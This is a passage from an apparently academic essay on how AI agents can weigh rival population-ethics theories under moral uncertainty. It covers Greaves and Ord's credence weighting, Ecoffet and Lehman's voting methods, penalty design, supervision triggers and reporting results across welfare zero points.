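They show that for large enough populations the choice of scale stops mattering, as long as the scale doesn't change with population size. Suppose an agent has 1 per cent credence in the total view (with z = 0) and 99 per cent in the average view, and that a point counts the same in both. Adding one newcomer at 5 to the four residents raises the total by 5 and lowers the average by 0.2. The expected change is 0.05 − 0.198, which is negative, so the agent declines. Adding sixteen newcomers at 5 instead raises the total by 80 and lowers the average by 0.8. The expected change is then 0.8 − 0.792, which is positive, so the agent creates all sixteen.

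If each point of average welfare counted a million times as much, the agent would need about 20 million newcomers instead of 16. An operator of digital minds might be able to supply that many. So an agent that can copy minds can make the population large enough for the total view to determine its choice, even if its designer considered that view 99 per cent likely to be false.

Greaves and Ord also apply the argument to human extinction, with deliberately rough numbers. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If a point of welfare for someone alive today counts the same in both theories, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing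 people opposes it. A credence of about 1 per cent in the total view is therefore enough to favour the sacrifice.

Strictly speaking, the view that ends up determining the agent's choices is a critical-level view. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several critical levels has exactly the same effect as putting all of that credence in their weighted average. With 40 per cent in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical level of 5, the agent acts as if it had 50 per cent in a critical level of 1. The same is true of an uncertain z. If the average critical level is above the welfare of the extra people, the agent will strongly favour not creating them when there would be many of them.

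One objection is that this method lets an unlikely theory determine the decision merely because it assigns enormous stakes. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire shouldn't determine anyone's decisions. They also discuss Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet and you refuse, even though accepting has the higher expected value. They think their result about extinction is more like buying home insurance, because nobody who knows the field should have less than about 1 per cent credence in the total view. But the method also implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion at any credence in the total view above zero, and they accept that this may be a good reason to modify the method for extreme cases.

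They also consider only complete rankings, so a designer who believes in neutral ranges can't include that belief in their calculation. Some ways of setting the scale are designed to give theories equal influence, which makes it harder for one theory to dominate.

### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents based on that idea of an equal say. They tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it or pushes a large man in front of it. One theory counted all harms, and the other mainly counted harms the agent caused.

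In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast over an episode. The designer weights the votes by credence. In a single decision, each learner casts all its votes for its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, however little is at stake for it. Apart from minor glitches, the agent also never chose a compromise that was second best for both theories. In the four-resident example with z = 0, this method would choose Add if the total view had slightly more credence and End if the average view did, but never Improve.

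In variance voting, the program computes each theory's value for every option, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The agent using this method did find the compromise in the trolley worlds. For the four residents, with equal credence in total and average welfare, the method gives Improve 0.22, Add 0.21, End 0.15 and Keep −0.59, so Improve, which helps the worst-off resident, wins narrowly.

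But Ecoffet and Lehman found that adding an option can change the agent's choice even when that option ranks last under both theories. When they added such a "doomsday" action, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The choice changes in the four-resident example too. If the agent can also reduce everyone to welfare 0, the scores become 0.55 for Add and 0.54 for Improve, so it creates a fifth resident instead. The designer still has to set the total view's zero point.

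*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives up some of this symmetry between theories. It lets a designer rank them, so that a lower-ranked theory matters only where the higher-ranked ones leave a choice. For theories of equal rank, it compares arguments about how each policy might turn out. If a designer ranked a rule against killing first and total welfare second, the agent would reject End at any z, but the choice between Add and Improve would still depend on z.

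*Accounting for Context* (2026) questions the fixed credences that Ecoffet and Lehman assumed. It examines how the context of a decision affects the credence in each theory, and how this changes the combined verdict. That seems realistic, since someone might trust average welfare more in school planning than in disaster relief. But the designer must then also choose how credences depend on context, and that choice could determine who lives.

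### What a designer can do

The simplest precaution is to bar the agent from acts that change the population. That leaves only Keep and Improve in the four-resident example, and the agent chooses Improve at every z. But the agent also can't save lives under this rule, since a treatment that keeps a resident alive changes how long people live. The rule therefore suits a system that schedules home repairs much better than one that runs a hospital. It is also hard to apply, because many ordinary policies affect when people have children.

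Separate rules for creating, prolonging and ending lives allow the agent to do more. A designer could forbid killing outright, use a low z for prolonging lives, and require a person's approval for every new life. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish good and bad, which come in degrees, from right and wrong, which don't. If the designer expresses "killing is wrong" as a penalty of 100 points, the agent will kill whenever killing earns it more than 100. To forbid killing outright, the designer has to remove it from the available actions.

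The sizes of such penalties are also rather arbitrary. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, report that programmers usually set them by hand and adjust them by trial and error, and that published penalties for a collision by a self-driving car range from −10 to −1,000.

Separate rules cause problems under uncertainty. Thomas explains that the asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones is hard to reconcile with expected value theory. For example, an agent that counts only the bad lives prevents every birth that carries some risk of misery. Separate rules also make the result depend on history. An agent that uses z = 1 for existing people and z = 5 for new ones would not create somebody with welfare 3, but it would protect that person if an operator had already created them.

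Eckersley suggests that the agent act on its own if one option is much more likely than any other to be best, and ask for supervision otherwise. Six of Dupret and Plant's eight estimates favour Add and the other two favour End. If all eight are equally likely and the required margin is 40 percentage points, the agent would create a fifth resident without asking. It would never choose Improve without asking, although Improve is the only option that beats Keep at every z. Another of Eckersley's rules draws at random from the options that are sufficiently likely to be best. If 25 per cent is sufficient, the agent would choose End and kill the resident a quarter of the time.

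A better trigger for supervision is the kind of act, so the agent has to ask before it ends or creates any life. But this is slow if the agent manages thousands of digital minds, and the supervisors may just approve whatever it proposes. Eckersley warns that people often don't question automated advice enough, miss important principles, and make series of decisions that lead to bad results. The agent also can't ask the people whose existence is at stake.

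Developers can also publish how an agent's choices change with the zero point. This takes little computation for a summed reward, because the return is W − zN, where W is total welfare and N is the number of person-steps. If the developer records W and N for each policy, anyone can work out the score at any z without running the agent again. For the four residents, the published result would list the two values of z, 3 and 4, at which the agent's choice changes. Sometimes the options will all lead to the same choice. Arrhenius and colleagues raise the possibility that all the rival theories support the same climate policy, in which case the dispute between them wouldn't matter in practice.

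Rescoring finished policies doesn't show what the agent would have learned with a different z. To find that out, the developer has to retrain the agent or give it z as an input during training. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly gave their agents credences as an input, so that a designer could change the credences later without retraining.

Developers would also have to report shifts they made for technical reasons. Rigley and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver disaster aid, with a reward based on predicted deaths, people affected and damage. They subtracted the highest value on the map from every location's reward so that the drone wouldn't circle over the neediest places to collect more reward. The subtraction was sensible for a drone that had to reach a destination, but anyone who reused the reward for an agent that affects how long people live would need to know about it.

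A developer who publishes a range still has to choose an action and decide how wide to make the range. For the four residents, a developer who ended the range at z = 3.9 could truthfully report that the agent never kills anyone.
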